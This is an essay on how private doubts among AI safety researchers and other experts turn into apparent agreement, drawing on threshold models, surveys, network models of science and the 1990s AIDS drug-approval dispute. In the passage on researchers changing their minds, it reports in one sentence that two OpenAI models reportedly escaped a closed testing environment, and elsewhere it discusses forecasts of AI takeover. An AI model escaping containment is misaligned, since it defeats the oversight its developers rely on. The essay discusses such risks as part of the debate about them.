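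Yudkowsky asked people to measure their work by how much it improved humanity's log odds of survival, without telling anyone to stop working. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Doubling the odds adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the starting probability. It raises a 50% chance of survival to 67%, and a 1% chance to just under 2%. A researcher who thinks survival has a 1% chance can therefore score as highly as an optimist who starts at 50%, although she adds about one percentage point and the optimist adds 17. Log odds rise whenever the probability does, so the change of scale doesn't affect which plan is best, but it gives discouraged people a goal they can still reach.

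Yudkowsky seems to accept the first premise and offer a way around it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* reads him that way, warning that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing, even when some action would be better than the rest. Other readers found his approach discouraging too. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the forecast for the sake of argument but calls the framing "demotivating and depressing". Its title refers to card players who, when losing, assume that the card they need will come up and play accordingly. The two slogans recommend much the same work, so the choice between them depends on the temperament of the person doing it.

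MIRI's pessimism about alignment research led it to try another approach, whether or not the new one is any good. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because its staff had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) gave the new objective as persuading the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. One reader praised the change but wondered whether people hired partly for their optimism about solving alignment could become campaigners.

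### A conditional forecast, and a certain one

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, took the campaign to the public in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Zach Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, was grateful to them for bringing AI safety to a wide audience. But he disagreed that doom was inevitable, and said that presenting it as "a foregone conclusion" did not help solve the problem. Robinson is also a trustee of the trust that helps choose the board of Anthropic, a company trying to build the kind of AI the book warns about.

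His criticism is only partly fair to the book. The title begins with "if", and the book calls on governments to make sure that nobody builds superhuman AI, which would be pointless if doom were inevitable. But it presents doom as almost certain if someone does build it, which leaves readers who think companies will do so with very little hope. The book could also put off potential recruits who find this claim extreme.

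Robinson's other argument was about accuracy. He cited a 2022 exercise in which skilled forecasters and AI researchers put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at roughly 0.4% to 3%. He also cited a study that found no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and on long-term ones. But if a good short-term record doesn't predict long-term accuracy, the skilled forecasters' low estimates and Yudkowsky's high one both deserve little weight.

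Other critics also addressed the argument itself. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog published *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, and Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that the blogger was engaging in good faith and had got the most important part right. The two could disagree about whether the forecast was true without deciding whether anyone should have voiced it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a bleak forecast in Toronto in November 2026. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", roughly a coin flip if development continues at full speed. He reportedly put the risk for the next year alone at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

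Robinson's complaint about foregone conclusions doesn't apply to Christiano, who gave probabilities and said what would lower them. He hopes governments will slow AI development, although he thinks the risk would remain very high even then. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he says the AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. If they do pause and no takeover follows, people will probably call him an alarmist, and he will have no way to prove that his warning had prevented one.

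## How private doubt turns into apparent agreement

When a researcher keeps a doubt to herself, her colleagues take her silence for agreement and become a little more reluctant to voice their own doubts. Their silence then has the same effect on her. A field can therefore look united behind a strategy that half its members expect to fail, even if nobody tried to suppress dissent.

### Private and public opinion

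Timur Kuran set out a theory of why people hide their doubts in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), partly to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked stable until the year they fell. In his account, someone choosing what to say in public weighs how much her words will change the group's decision, how they will affect her reputation, and how satisfying it would be to say what she really thinks. One person hardly changes a large group's decision, so in practice she weighs her reputation against the satisfaction of speaking honestly.

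Preference falsification means stating a view one doesn't hold, which goes further than self-censorship. An alignment researcher who expects her lab's main approach to fail censors herself if she stays silent when it comes up, and falsifies her preference if she praises it. If Dan Hendrycks is right that some groups privately agreed with the November 2026 statement against Anthropic but were afraid to sign it, those groups censored themselves.

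Silent doubt can look much like agreement to colleagues. Suppose 60 of a field's 100 members doubt its strategy, but only ten of them say so. Anyone who takes silence for agreement will conclude that 90 members support the strategy, even though 60 doubt it. This is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members misjudge what most of the others believe. Each of the 50 silent doubters thinks she belongs to a small minority, and because people tend to suspect a lone critic of disloyalty, she has more reason to stay silent.

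Preference falsification and pluralistic ignorance can also occur separately. Everyone in a department may know that everyone else has given up on a project but still praise it to visitors. Or people may speak freely but misjudge one another's views because a few members with unusual opinions do most of the writing.

There is some evidence that people change their real opinions to fit a norm they have imagined. In the early 1990s the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that Princeton students thought other students were more comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than they were themselves. Over one term the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they had misjudged, though the women's did not. Kuran expects a slower and more thorough change in politics, because newcomers never hear the arguments that people are afraid to make. After enough years there may be few private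 doubters left, and the agreement becomes real.

### A hundred people deciding whether to speak

The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) showed how much can depend on one person. Its main example was a riot, but the model works equally well for criticism. Suppose each of 100 people has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will, and the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 speaks first, which prompts the person with threshold 1. Two critics are enough for the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have spoken.

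If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the first person would still speak, but nobody would be willing to be second, so nobody else would speak. The average threshold would rise from 49.50 to 49.51, and the number of critics would fall from 100 to one. The same thing would happen if the person with threshold 1 had taken a job elsewhere. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting one of his two riots as the work of a crowd of radicals and the other as the work of a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

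Real thresholds won't form such a neat row, so Granovetter also tried a bell curve with an average of 25. Starting from silence, the number of speakers, r, rises until it reaches the lowest solution of

r = 100 × Φ((r − 25) / s)

where s is the standard deviation of the thresholds, a measure of how much people vary, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. If s is 12, about four people speak. If s is 13, nearly everyone does. The jump comes at about 12.2, and no survey of a research field could measure willingness to speak that precisely.

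One community can therefore look united while another with almost identical members appears to be in revolt. An observer can't infer from little visible dissent that members are convinced, or from a sudden outburst of it that they have changed their minds.

The model treats all critics alike, although in a research field one senior critic may embolden more people than ten students. It also assumes that everyone hears everyone else. More seriously, nobody can observe thresholds directly, so someone can choose thresholds after the fact that make the model fit almost any outcome. Kuran accepted a similar limit for the revolutions of 1989, which he thought were bound to surprise people.

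### What researchers think their colleagues think

Pluralistic ignorance is easier to measure than thresholds. Researchers can ask people what they think and what they expect their colleagues to think, then compare the answers. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) did this with about 125 alignment researchers. All three worked at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research. Some questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work, and "capabilities" research, which makes AI more powerful.

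| Subject | What respondents expected others to think | What respondents thought |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Likely | Most did not expect it |
| Alignment and capabilities research | Incompatible | Compatible |
| Significant alignment progress before AGI | Little hope | More hopeful than expected |
| Most promising research | Testing models and studying their inner workings | The same |

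Respondents also predicted the order of the less popular research directions well, with theoretical work near the bottom. This may have been easier than predicting views on timelines because researchers can see which projects their colleagues join, but learn about one another's timelines mostly from what people choose to write. Two respondents complained that the questions on capabilities research were unclear, so the wording may explain some of that gap.

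These respondents were more hopeful than they thought their peers were, whereas one would expect members of a field that suppresses pessimism to be gloomier in private than they seem. In the spring of 2024, the members who felt out of step may have been those who thought there was still time. Even so, respondents generally thought that current research was not on track to solve alignment, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development.

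AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on two web forums and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most were under 30, and only about 40% had been in the field for two years or more, although 18% said they led or helped lead an alignment organisation. The company also openly favoured neglected approaches to alignment, which gave it an interest in finding that researchers wanted more of them.

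If a survey's respondents are self-selected and aren't typical of the field, they may describe the field correctly and still appear to have misjudged it. AE Studio faced this objection over a parallel survey of about 250 effective altruists. Respondents gave work on AI and other existential risks an average of 3.84 out of 5 for how promising they found it, but predicted that others would give it 4.43. About a quarter agreed that causes concerned with the long-term future should be the movement's main focus, while respondents expected more than 40% to agree. AE Studio noted that the predictions matched the priorities of big funders better than those of the respondents, which suggests that people were inferring the community's opinions from how its money was spent.

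A researcher on the larger EA Survey replied that AE Studio seemed to have overstated how lukewarm effective altruists were about AI risk. In his data, staff at effective altruist organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity above global poverty and animal welfare. AE Studio answered that it had asked how promising each cause was, while the EA Survey asked about priorities for resources. But it acknowledged that its respondents' predictions were closer to the EA Survey's 2020 results than their own answers were. The two sides did not settle the matter. A similar bias could affect the alignment results, which are also out of date on timelines.

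The closest thing to a follow-up is a series of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) started it in June with *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, because the people they talked to had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stood. For the second round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), they put the questions to a panel of 14 researchers first and promised to compare the panel's answers with the community's. The first round asked people for their own views but not what they thought others believed, so it can't show whether they misjudge one another. Many of them also explained their votes under their own names, and signed comments are unlikely to reveal opinions that people hide.

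Climate scientists seem to misjudge one another differently. In *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts*, Wynes and colleagues (2024) asked 211 IPCC authors how much warming they expected and how much they thought their peers expected. Most expected more than 2 °C, and the median forecast was 2.7 °C by 2100. Authors' own forecasts correlated strongly with their guesses about their peers, so those with extreme views thought they were closer to the average than they were.

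The false consensus effect leads a doubter to assume that others share her doubts, unlike pluralistic ignorance, which makes her feel alone. An IPCC author who privately expected 3 °C of warming probably assumed, more or less correctly, that many colleagues expected something similar. If she still avoided saying in public that the world would miss 1.5 °C, she was more likely worried about what voters and ministers would do, or how activists would react. However, the correlation between authors' own forecasts and their estimates of colleagues' views could also arise because authors adjusted their forecasts to what they believed their colleagues thought. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

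### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and of "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that he thought their safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not call it fake. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested.

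Coxon also described something close to preference falsification. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his claim that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within an hour and a half that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance of this at more than 10% within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to solve it.

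Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, soon wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, and his colleague Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected further statements. Less than five hours after Coxon's post, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the pace of development "frankly terrifying", though he did not know what odds to put on literal extinction. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote later that day that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. By 12 September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were urging the industry to slow down, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026).

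### Whether beliefs changed or only what people said

Coxon was far from the first to speak, though this looks like Granovetter's first crowd, with him as the person whose threshold is zero. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists several earlier warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk freely about the risks, Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 saying that the world was in peril. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. After that letter, a worried employee had little reason to think she was alone.

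Hubinger had been public about his worries too. In November 2025 he published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, based on a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic. In it he recalled a talk from early 2024 in which he described three ways that training could produce misaligned AI, and gave them 5–10%, 10–15% and 20–25% chances of being catastrophic. By late 2025 he had cut the first to 1–5%, but the third still worried him most. These numbers aren't directly comparable with his later one, because a catastrophe need not kill everyone and he set no ten-year limit. But people who had read the post, including Marks and Benton, whom he thanked for their comments, should not have been surprised by his reply to Coxon.

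His opinion of existing systems also seems to have changed little. In 2025 he thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and in September 2026 he called the risk from existing models "low", according to Nairobi Law Monthly.

His wording and his audience changed most. The 2025 post was a long technical essay for specialists, with sections on "outer" and "inner" alignment. The 2026 reply mentioned killing all humans in its first sentence, and about 40 million people had seen it within two days. He wasn't contradicting his employer about the size of the danger. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Admitting that Anthropic had no plan was probably more awkward, a few weeks before the company was due to sell shares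 to the public.

Some people do seem to have changed their minds. A few hours before Coxon's post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, wrote that "for the first time" he was asking himself whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist had just described growing dangers and said he hoped the industry would slow down. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment earlier in the summer. Bad news like this could have alarmed many researchers at about the same time, even if none of them took courage from the others. Coxon probably did affect when people spoke up, because several of them were replying to him.

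People's later accounts of their earlier beliefs are weaker evidence than what they wrote at the time. Kuran noticed that once a government has fallen, people who were content with it have a reason to say they always hated it. Wang and Turner may well be right about their colleagues, but their position was already the popular one when they wrote. Hubinger's essay is better evidence because he published it ten months before anyone had heard of Coxon.

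On balance, most of these researchers were telling the public what they had already told one another. Coxon's complaint about softened language is plausible, but there is little sign of pluralistic ignorance inside the companies. The people surprised were mostly outsiders. Axios describes an online panic among millions of people who discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction.

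The threshold model also does little to explain why so many outsiders paid attention this time. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about one million for Sharma's. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen because it had turned against data centres in February and March. He also points to the availability cascade, a term Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a claim coming to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen with both true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he is right.

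A cascade can also silence people on the other side. An Anthropic researcher who puts the risk of extinction at one in a thousand could have said so in August without much trouble. In mid-September she would have been contradicting her best-known colleagues in front of a frightened public, and many readers would have assumed she was protecting her shares. An anonymous survey of AI company staff, covering their own estimates and their guesses about everyone else's, would show how many people like her there are.

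## What disagreement does for error correction

Doubters who stay quiet usually keep working on the same things as everyone else, so their field stops collecting evidence about the alternatives. The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the consequences in 2007 and 2010 using a computer model devised by two economists. In this model, a community can settle on the wrong answer even when its members are honest, share their results and revise their opinions exactly as the evidence requires.

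### Six doctors and two drugs

Each researcher in the model chooses between an old method, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse. She uses whichever she thinks is better, then updates her opinion by Bayes' rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with. She learns nothing about the new method from results obtained with the old one.

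Take six doctors. The old drug helps 50% of patients. The doctors know that the new one helps either 60% or 40%, and the truth is 60%. Doctors 1 and 4 think there is a 60% chance that the new drug is better, so they prescribe it. The other four put the chance at 40% and stay with the old drug. Each doctor treats ten patients a round. Every success with the new drug multiplies the odds that it is better by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and every failure divides them by 1.5:

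new odds = old odds × 1.5^(successes − failures)

In the first round, the drug helps six of Doctor 4's ten patients, which is a typical result. Doctor 1 is unlucky, and it helps only three of hers. What happens next depends on who sees these results. In a fully connected group, everybody sees both sets, while in a ring each doctor sees only her own results and those of her two neighbors.

| Doctor | Chance that the new drug is better, at the start | After one round, fully connected | After one round, ring |
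|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 23% |
| 2 | 40% | 23% | 12% |
| 3 | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| 4 | 60% | 40% | 77% |
| 5 | 40% | 23% | 60% |
| 6 | 40% | 23% | 12% |

In the fully connected group, everyone has seen the new drug succeed in nine of 20 cases, and nobody favours it any more. They all prescribe the old one, so they get no further results that could correct them. In the ring, Doctor 4 never hears about Doctor 1's patients, and her own results lead both her neighbours to prescribe the new drug. If every later batch is typical, all six doctors are using the better drug by the sixth round. The chance that everyone abandons the better drug after a single round is 13% in the fully connected group and 3% in the ring, where Doctors 1 and 4 would both have to be unlucky.

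A stubborn doctor can also save the fully connected group. If Doctor 4 had started out 90% sure of the new drug, she would still have been 80% sure after the bad news. She would have kept prescribing it, everyone would have seen her results, and with typical results all six doctors would have been using it by the fourth round. Zollman found that strong initial opinions can protect a group like this, but when he combined them with poor communication, the group could stay divided indefinitely.

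Doctor 4's stubbornness could have harmed her patients. If the new drug had been the worse one, treatment would have failed for about one extra patient in every ten until she gave it up. Three typical batches would have been enough to change her mind. A doctor who starts out 100% sure never changes her mind, whatever happens to her patients.

### How much the model can bear

Zollman believed that sparser networks would be more reliable at any setting of the model. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) tried many more settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* and found that the advantage usually vanished. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring beat the fully connected group by less than two percentage points when the methods' success rates were 50% and 51%. At 50% and 52.5%, it did no better. In groups of 100 with almost identical methods, the ring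 always found the right answer and the fully connected group found it 99.12% of the time, but the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds and the fully connected group took 20.

Keeping researchers apart helps only when there are few of them, they collect little data at a time, and it is hard to tell which method is better. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think other remedies are better, such as including stubborn or curious researchers who keep testing the less popular method, or requiring more data before anyone drops it. These remedies preserve variety without hiding good data from anyone. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022), which ran the model on a record of real people's changing contacts, also found that the outcome depended on the model's settings.

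In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) reviews models and laboratory experiments, which agree fairly well that trying a variety of approaches helps a group with hard problems but does little for easy ones. In several experiments, groups searching for a good solution did better when members saw less of one another's work. Many of the models' other predictions remain untested. Zollman also points out that exploring is a public good. The explorer bears the burden of trying something that will probably be worse, while everyone shares the benefit, so people left to themselves may explore too little.

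### Acting against one's own evidence

Zollman's doctors don't mind being the odd one out. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, gave the researchers in a similar model a preference for doing what their neighbours do. If *a* of her neighbours use the old method and *b* use the new one, a researcher values the two methods at

old: k(a − b) + her estimate of the old method's success rate

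new: k(b − a) + her estimate of the new method's success rate

where k measures how much she cares about fitting in. In groups of ten, with true success rates of 50% and 55%, the researchers ended up using the better method 96% of the time when k was close to zero, and 55% of the time when it was 0.1. That is strong pressure. At 0.1, a majority of a single neighbour counts for four times as much as the real difference between the methods, so these groups were doing little better than tossing a coin.

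When k was 1, everyone acted alike in 99% of the runs, but they all believed in what they were doing in only 16%. In the rest, some members thought the other method was better but never tried it, which is close to what Kuran calls preference falsification. Weatherall and O'Connor give the example of Charles Maitland, an English physician of the 1720s who knew that deliberately giving people a mild case of smallpox protected them from a severe one, but was reluctant to do it in front of his colleagues. Conformity did less damage in the model when one method was much better than the other, and more when there were more methods to choose from. With five methods and k at 0.5, the groups found the best one only 19% of the time.

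People can waste good evidence even if they care only about being right. Zollman describes a bag that holds mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns to draw three in private and then announce which colour they think is more common. If you go fourth and draw two blue and one red after the first three people have all said red, you will say red too. The first person must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your draw, and the other two announcements make red a little more likely. Everyone after you will also say red. Yet the second and third people may have drawn the same as you and reasoned the same way, so the four of you could have drawn seven blue marbles and five red. In experiments, some people ignored the earlier announcements and reported what they had drawn, which helped everyone who came later.

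AIDS treatment in the early 1990s was the kind of problem where these models suggest disagreement is valuable. The available drugs differed little, most trials were small, and many people wanted the treatments to work.

### Approving drugs on early evidence

Researchers had to wait years for some patients to die before they could tell whether an AIDS drug kept people alive. A surrogate marker is a laboratory measurement that stands in for survival or good health. The usual marker was the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys, in a cubic millimetre of blood. Later, researchers also measured viral load, the amount of HIV in the blood.

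In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally introduced accelerated approval. A company could sell a drug for a life-threatening disease if the drug improved a marker that was reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, provided the company then tested for the real benefit. Activists had campaigned for this. Epstein quotes Project Inform, a San Francisco group that advised patients on treatment, asking how much one needs to know about combustion "when the house is burning down". An FDA official gave a counterexample from heart medicine, where certain drugs improved the accepted marker but tripled the risk of death from cardiac arrest.

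The first results were encouraging. The FDA approved a drug called ddI in 1991 largely because it raised CD4 counts, and a year later a trial confirmed that it helped patients. Concorde, a British and French trial, then tested AZT in people who had HIV but no symptoms. Researchers gave 877 of them AZT immediately and 872 a placebo until they fell ill. In April 1993 they reported that the people treated early had higher CD4 counts but had not lived longer. Three-year survival was 92% in the early treatment group and 93% in the placebo group.

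Defenders of early treatment objected that Concorde had used twice the dose doctors were by then prescribing, and that 282 people in the placebo group had switched to AZT before they became ill, which would blur any difference between the groups. The second objection was a fair criticism of the survival result but a weaker defense of the CD4 count as a marker, because the switching should have blurred the difference in CD4 counts too, and that difference remained. In June 1993 another trial found that AZT combined with ddC, a drug the FDA had approved the year before, raised CD4 counts more than AZT alone but did not prolong life.

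### The letter about saquinavir

Saquinavir was the first protease inhibitor to enter clinical trials. These drugs block an enzyme that HIV needs to reproduce, while AZT and related drugs block a different one. In May 1994 saquinavir's maker, the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, had results from a 24-week trial in people who had already taken AZT.

| Treatment | People | CD4 count rose by 25 cells or 25% | Deaths |
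|---|---|---|---|
| AZT, ddC and saquinavir | 95 | 63% | 0 |
| AZT and saquinavir | 98 | 53% | 2 |
| AZT and ddC | 100 | 33% | 0 |

The trial had too few deaths to show whether saquinavir saved lives, as its own summary stated. The dose was also a problem, because only about 4% of the drug reached the bloodstream and Roche had never established how much of it patients could tolerate. Mark Harrington, of the Treatment Action Group (TAG), had raised this in 1992 as a community representative on the committee planning the trial. In *Ten Texts on Saquinavir*, a collection of documents from the dispute, Harrington (2001) recalls that the committee's chair and the trial's lead investigator then went into the hallway with Roche's representative, looked at some papers, and came back to say that the dose was fine.

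On 16 June 1994 eight people from TAG and three other AIDS organisations wrote to David Kessler, the head of the FDA. They asked him not to invite Roche to apply for accelerated approval yet, and proposed a large, simple trial instead. Almost anyone with fewer than 500 CD4 cells could join and take whichever older drugs they liked. Researchers would randomly assign them to receive saquinavir or a placebo as well, and would count illnesses and deaths. People who had run out of other treatments could get saquinavir through a separate programme. By September, according to Time, TAG had in mind an 18,000-person trial of protease inhibitors lasting two to five years.

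The size was not extravagant. For a trial to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference, the number of people it needs in each group is roughly

n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions who get sicker or die in the two groups. Roche planned one trial with 300 people in each group, on the assumption that its drug would cut that proportion from 25% to 12% in a year. About 180 people per group would be enough to detect such a large effect. But TAG noted that the only benefit anyone had yet found in similar patients was a relative improvement of 15%. To detect a fall of that size, from 25% to about 21%, Roche would have needed about 2,650 people per group.

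### Access and answers

Roche got hold of the letter and, by Harrington's account, faxed it to scores of activist groups. The financial weekly *Barron's* put the dispute on its cover in August and quoted TAG's Spencer Cox on the dangers of fast approval. For a few weeks Cox was, in Harrington's words, "the most hated AIDS activist in America". *POZ* reported that an unsigned leaflet at a meeting of ACT UP New York had called TAG's members a "genocidal, patriarchal elite". When an FDA advisory committee considered accelerated approval that September, more than forty activist groups presented their positions, and TAG was in the minority.

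The opposition's best-known spokesman was Martin Delaney, the founder of Project Inform. He wanted the FDA to approve protease inhibitors as soon as possible, even if nobody yet knew how well they worked, because dying people had little to lose by trying them. He had argued since 1991 that long survival trials were becoming impossible because patients would not stay in them for two or three years while better drugs appeared. Others feared that small companies could not afford such trials and would abandon AIDS research. Jeff Getty, of ACT UP/Golden Gate in San Francisco, told POZ that his medicine cabinet had a space he had expected a protease inhibitor to fill by November.

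Several of TAG's members had HIV themselves, and some had helped to win the faster approvals they now criticised. "We were naive," Cox told Time. Roche had promised to study ddC further after the FDA approved it, but had not. TAG expected the same to happen with saquinavir, because once the drug was on sale, Roche would have less reason to test it and patients would have less reason to join a trial that might give them a placebo. Researchers might also feel obliged to compare every later protease inhibitor with saquinavir, although nobody had shown that saquinavir was better than nothing. In Zollman's model, a community stops learning about a method when everyone gives it up. TAG worried about the opposite case, in which everyone takes a drug and nobody is left to compare them with.

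TAG insisted that it supported both early access and accelerated approval, and accused its opponents of misrepresenting it. But its opponents had not simply misread the letter, because TAG had asked the FDA to put off one particular approval and was proposing a trial that might last five years.

### The truce and the approval

The FDA kept accelerated approval, and Kessler promised companies clearer guidelines. Roche roughly doubled one of its trials to about 3,000 people. Abbott, which was developing a rival protease inhibitor called ritonavir, ran a trial using TAG's design. Patients took any older drugs they chose, plus either ritonavir or a placebo.

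The activists made peace over expanded access to saquinavir, which both sides had wanted all along. POZ's *Kissy-Kissy* (1995) reported on 1 February that TAG, Project Inform and ACT UP's Treatment and Data committee had joined a petition for a programme that would supply the drug to patients before its approval. They still disagreed about evidence, but such a programme would let some patients have the drug without the FDA having to declare that it worked. Roche opened a programme with 4,000 places later that year, only a few weeks before the approval hearing, which was too late for it to yield much information on safety.

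In September 1994 TAG published its conditions for supporting accelerated approval of a protease inhibitor. The company had to provide early access, show acceptable safety and good results on the markers, and have trials under way that were likely to show whether the drug prolonged life. In November 1995 TAG told the FDA's committee that Roche had substantially met these conditions for saquinavir, and supported approval. It also asked for a prominent warning that the drug might make other protease inhibitors less effective. The FDA approved saquinavir the next month, for use in combination with older drugs.

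### Who was right

In May 1996 Roche announced that saquinavir, combined with one of the older drugs, had prolonged the lives of people with advanced AIDS. TAG had asked the FDA to hold saquinavir back, and some of those who died in 1994 and 1995 might have lived longer with it. Delaney's side was also largely right about markers, though not about CD4 counts alone. By the end of the 1990s the FDA was accepting a lasting fall in viral load as grounds for full approval.

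TAG was right about the trials. Abbott's trial of ritonavir enrolled 1,090 people, and Epstein reports that 4.8% of those on the drug died, compared with 8.4% on placebo. The FDA gave ritonavir full approval within days. Patients had been willing to join a placebo trial, and it produced an answer in months. It needed far fewer than 18,000 people because ritonavir worked much better than TAG had assumed. Trials like this one, which recorded both deaths and viral load, also gave regulators better grounds for trusting viral load as a marker.

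TAG's worry about the dose was justified too. In 1997 Roche said its new formulation of saquinavir delivered at least eight times as much of the drug to the body as the old one. That year researchers reported on 72 people who had taken the old formulation for about two years on average. Some switched to indinavir, another protease inhibitor, and after eight weeks their viral load had fallen by about 74%. Many people who had never taken a protease inhibitor saw falls of 99% or more. The comparison is rough, since the patients who switched had also taken AZT and other drugs one after another, but it suggests that weak doses of saquinavir had bred viruses that could resist later protease inhibitors.

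Harrington argues that if saquinavir had gone on sale a year earlier, thousands of people would have developed resistance to it and gained less from ritonavir and indinavir, which reached the market in early 1996. He played a leading part in the dispute, and the FDA also had doubts about Roche's data, so it is hard to know how much of the delay was due to TAG. His argument also depends on good luck, as he partly admits, because nobody knew in June 1994 that much better drugs were less than two years away. If those drugs had taken another five years, the same caution would have led to more deaths and prevented fewer.

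On balance, TAG was closer to right about what the evidence showed and what saquinavir might do to later treatment. Its opponents had a reasonable view of what people with a year to live should be free to try. The clearest gain was in the trials, since Roche enlarged one of its own and Abbott adopted TAG's design. Harrington regrets that TAG did not consult other activists before it sent the letter. Consulting them might have spared TAG some of the anger without weakening its argument.

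### Peter Duesberg and AIDS denial

Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, was an authority on retroviruses, the family to which HIV belongs. In 1987 he argued that HIV was harmless and could not cause AIDS. He later blamed the disease on recreational drugs and on AZT, a drug used to treat it.

One of Duesberg's early objections was good. Researchers could find HIV in so few cells that it was hard to see how the virus could ruin the immune system. *Science* printed a debate between Duesberg and his critics in 1988, and other researchers kept working on the puzzle. Epstein reports that by 1993, better laboratory methods had revealed far more infected cells, many of them outside the bloodstream.

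Duesberg's alternative theory, that recreational drugs and AZT caused AIDS, could also be tested. Many British men with haemophilia had caught HIV from clotting products, but others had not. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that, among those with severe haemophilia, about 8 in every 1,000 uninfected men died each year, the same as before the epidemic, while the rate among infected men had reached 81 per 1,000 by the early 1990s. Recreational drugs could hardly explain the difference. AZT did not seem to be the cause either, because people in the Concorde trial who took a high dose from the start died no sooner than those who waited, but Duesberg did not change his mind.

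Some people with HIV found comfort in Peter Duesberg's theory that the virus does not cause AIDS. POZ reports that Michael Bellefountaine and David Pasquarelli, two leaders of ACT UP San Francisco, read his book *Inventing the AIDS Virus* after testing positive. "It was the only thing that gave me hope," Pasquarelli said. By 2000 their group was urging young people not to take HIV tests and asking Congress to stop paying for AIDS services. Its members disrupted other organisations' meetings and took their unpopularity as further proof that they were right. They also argued, with some justification, that disruption was a traditional ACT UP tactic. ACT UP/Golden Gate, whose members had badly wanted the HIV drug saquinavir in 1994, changed its name to Survive AIDS to avoid being confused with the San Francisco group.

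Denial did far more harm in South Africa. President Thabo Mbeki took an interest in the deniers' arguments, and in 2000 he appointed Duesberg and several others to an advisory panel on AIDS, alongside mainstream scientists. That July, about 5,000 researchers signed the Durban Declaration, which affirmed that HIV causes AIDS. Mbeki's government restricted nevirapine, a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, to a small number of sites until the Constitutional Court ordered it to widen access in 2002. The government did not adopt a national treatment plan until late 2003.

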